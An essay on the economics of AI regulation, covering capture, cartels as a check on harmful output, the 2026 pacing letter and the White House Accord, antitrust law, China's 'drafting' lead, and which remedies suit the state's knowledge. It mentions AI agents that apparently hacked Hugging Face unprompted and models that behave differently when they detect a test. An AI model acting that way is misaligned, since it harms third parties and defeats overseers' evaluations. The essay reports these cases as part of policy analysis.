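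Cochrane's historical evidence for capture comes largely from the 1970s, when America deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones, and the harm that defenders of the rules had predicted didn't appear. The board that controlled air routes hadn't let in a new major airline in forty years. This is a strong case against letting officials decide who may compete and at what price. But Congress left the safety rules for aircraft in place, and flying kept getting safer, so the episode is weak evidence against safety rules.

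### Miller's case for intervention

James Miller taught from the same textbook but reached the opposite conclusion. He thinks the risk from AI is planetary, so a contract to cover the harm would need the consent of eight billion people and their descendants.

He then argues that the problem is harder when the harm is delayed. A homeowner will repair a roof that would fail in ten years, even if he is selling the house this year, because buyers will pay more for a house with a sound roof. A politician can't sell the country when he leaves office, so he has less reason to prevent a harm that arrives later. With AI, voters and experts also disagree about whether the harm exists.

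Miller also does not expect individual conscience to help much. A researcher who thinks her work is dangerous can tell herself that if she quits, the lab will hire someone nearly as good. If she is 5 percent better than her replacement, the lab loses about 5 percent of one researcher's work. This excuse is weaker for a chief executive, who can move the whole company's money from capability to safety.

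Miller has identified the market failure that Cochrane asks for, at least for people who accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous. But given his point about politicians, he hasn't shown how regulation would fix it. Instead, he suggests letting the AI companies collude, because a cartel that innovates less might be the lesser evil. He draws on Adam Smith's complaint that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices. Miller concedes that the firms could become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

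### When a cartel helps

Economists condemn cartels because they cut output to raise prices. But if the output harms outsiders, competition produces too much of it, and a cartel may come closer to the right amount. James Buchanan worked out what this implies for taxes in 1969.

Suppose customers value the first unit of a product at $100 and each further unit at $1 less than the one before, and every unit costs $20 to make. Competing firms sell 80 units at $20. A cartel makes the most profit by selling 40 at $60. The table shows the gains each arrangement wastes.

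| Harm to outsiders per unit | Best output | Waste under competition | Waste under a cartel | Waste if the cartel also pays a tax equal to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| $20 | 60 | $200 | $200 | $450 |
| $40 | 40 | $800 | $0 | $200 |
| $60 | 20 | $1,800 | $200 | $50 |

The cartel does better than competition once the harm exceeds $20 a unit. A tax equal to the harm is the standard remedy for an externality, and it works perfectly on the competing firms here. But Buchanan argued that the same tax can make matters worse when a monopolist is already holding output down, as the last column illustrates.

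The argument carries over to AI only if the cartel cuts back on the harmful activity. If the labs agreed to charge more for chatbots but kept racing, they would have extra money for dangerous research. A useful agreement would limit the training of more dangerous systems and leave prices to competition.

An agreement among AI labs to slow down might be profitable even if AI weren't dangerous. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build and earns $2 billion a month until a better one replaces it. If that happens every six months, a lab makes $4 billion a year after costs. If all the labs agree to replace their models once a year, it makes $14 billion. Executives who sincerely worry about safety would therefore propose the same agreement as those who only want higher profits, and customers would wait longer for improvements either way.

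### The letter, the essay and the Accord

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Zvi endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it calls for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that the labs may all need to slow down, but none can do so alone without losing ground to the others.

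A free-market economist could support this request without abandoning Cochrane's test. Tools for checking whether a rival has stopped training are a public good, so no lab has much reason to pay for them. On the Cato podcast, Cochrane praised the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines as a rare case of successful steering. A similar promise to buy a working verification system would reward success without requiring officials to know how to build one.

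In a statement dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" eight days later. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto summarises the essay's three stages as independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China.

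The White House Accord of 29 September is much less ambitious. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that they had agreed to police themselves. The terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The terms don't limit how fast a company develops AI, so they might reduce carelessness at any given speed but don't relieve the pressure to race. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would have had little reason to sign a limit on speed.

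### Cheating, and the law against not cheating

George Stigler, one of the economists behind the theory of capture, argued in 1964 that cartels tend to break down because members secretly undercut each other. Free-market economists have usually found this reassuring, but the same incentive to cheat could undermine a safety pact.

Suppose two labs each earn 10 a month if both go slowly and 5 if both race. If one races secretly while the other goes slowly, it earns 16 a month until it is caught, and then both race. If the contest will last another year on average, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than about seven months. If the contest will last six months on average, that threshold falls to less than four months. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster as the end of the contest approaches, which is also when a lead is most valuable.

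The evaluators in Amodei's first stage would therefore check whether companies were keeping to a pacing pact, much as a cartel's accountants check whether its members are keeping to the agreed price. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which would be quick enough in this example. But Anthropic had invited METR in and still removed much of the evidence from the public report.

American law makes the problem worse. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but condemn agreements to restrict output without hearing any justification. An agreement to stop developing products looks like an agreement to restrict output. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties for defectors, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove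 that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be a defence either. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about engineers whose professional code forbade them to bid against each other on price. They argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American law against cartels. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. He also thinks a lab's lawyers could reasonably advise against testing this in court, because a company that loses pays three times the damages.

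The first lawsuit came within days of Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wouldn't wait for one. But a company may slow down on its own, and praising a rival's proposal doesn't necessarily mean accepting it.

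Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing law only partly protects such agreements, for example through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which treats joint research more leniently. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needs special protection or whether existing principles already distinguish it from collusion. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured talks about safety instead.

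Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order the labs to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The order would also deter cheating better than a private pact. But a government-enforced cartel can last for decades, as the airlines' did, so the order would need to expire unless Congress renewed it.

### Would China take the lead?

Cochrane says America can slow AI at home but not in China. This is probably the most common objection to pacing, and it assumes that Chinese labs would not slow down if American labs did.

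ChinaTalk challenged that assumption in December 2026, arguing that much of Chinese labs' speed comes from following American ones. The article calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Chinese labs train their models on the output of American ones (distillation), buy training material cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods others have shown to work. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

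The larger figure builds on work by the think tank IFP. American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months.

A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American labs gave up half their compute, their lead without drafting would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If Chinese labs still won back half of that lead by drafting, about five months would remain. If they still won back six and a half months, about three would remain. That would be a real loss, but American labs would still be ahead.

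A complete stop would be riskier. If Chinese labs continued at their usual rate, they would catch up with the Americans in about seven months with drafting and about 13 without it. On these figures, America could pause alone for several months and stay ahead, but not for two years.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about letting American labs keep building models but having them test each one longer before release. If a model comes out six months later, Chinese labs have to wait six more months to copy it, so the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't pacing, because capability inside the labs keeps growing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased model, so delaying releases, the policy that best protects the American lead, would not have prevented that attack.

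The estimates are rough, because IFP had few experiments to go on and other researchers' figures vary widely. Anthropic says, based on early evidence, that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, leaving more room to slow down, but slowing down would no longer deprive Chinese labs of much. Still, the estimates weaken the claim that any American slowdown hands China the lead.

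Reactions in the US and China don't make an agreement with China likely. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) concludes that governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail.

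### What each remedy asks the state to know

If ignorance is the main reason to distrust regulators, it makes sense to compare remedies by how much knowledge they require.

| Remedy | What officials have to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused an accident, and how much harm it did | The company can't pay |
| Disclosure | What to ask, and whether the answers are true | Nobody acts on the answers |
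| Audits | Who is competent to judge a lab's precautions | The lab chooses and pays its own judge |
| Licensing | Whether a model is safe enough, before anyone uses it | Delay, censorship and protection from rivals |
| Tax on compute | How much danger an extra unit of compute adds | Harmless uses pay as much as dangerous ones |
| Pause | When to stop, and when to start again | Lost benefits, and rivals who carry on |

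Courts need the least foresight, because they judge harm that has already happened. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally against reflexively passing new laws whenever a new technology appears. But old laws can have gaps. American law already makes hacking a crime, but only when a person breaks in intentionally, and OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

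Disclosure requires a little more of officials but interferes with very little. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators as well as to the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents, but is cautious about how much the European law guarantees. Disclosure also makes the other remedies work better, since victims, insurers and customers can't respond to an accident they never hear about.

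Audit results depend on who pays the auditor. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Esther Duflo and three co-authors reported in 2013 that when factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely said that dirty plants met the limits. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, false reports fell by about 80 percent and the plants polluted less. AI labs could pay into a similar fund, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, as there is for factory smoke.

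Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, opposes government tests of AI models before release and prefers safety management systems. Airlines use these systems to look for hazards continuously, and the regulator checks that they do. If AI companies did the same, officials would need to understand how a company handles danger, which is easier than predicting what a new model will do.

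Licensing requires the most knowledge, and drug regulation shows how it can help or harm. In the early 1960s, the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, sparing the country most of the birth defects it caused elsewhere. Congress then tightened the rules for all drugs. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the tighter rules had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and had harmed patients more than they helped.

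With his June 2026 proposal, Amodei tries to limit what officials would have to judge. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) lists four subjects for mandatory tests: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Testers can check fairly easily whether a model finds software flaws, but loss of control is much harder to test for because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Koonin, in a Hoover Institution working paper, prefers measures achievable under real-world constraints.

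Expertise also affects how well regulation works. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares California's vetoed AI bill, S.B. 1047, with older rules that failed or backfired, and recommends technical expertise and rules that can adapt. For example, Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838 but set no real standards for boilers or inspectors, and boilers kept exploding. A second law in 1852 set technical standards and created a professional inspection service, and deaths fell. Cochrane would point out, however, that the inspectors had learned from many explosions.

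Officials can count chips, but to tax compute they would also have to guess the right rate, and a flat tax would be the same per chip for a hospital's chatbot as for a dangerous training run. The tax would also need frequent adjustment, because if algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, they will make up for a halving of compute in less than eight months. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when harm rises steeply beyond some point, a limit on quantity is safer than a tax, because a tax that is slightly too low can let the industry go past that point. This favours a cap on the largest training runs, if anyone can estimate roughly where the danger begins.

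The forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* warns that promoting regulation without answering critics of the regulatory state seems harmful. A pause does not fully answer those critics. Officials can order every lab to stop without understanding any model, but to end the pause sensibly, they would need to know whether AI had become safe enough. A licensing agency would have to know the same thing, and a pause would leave officials with fewer new models to learn from.
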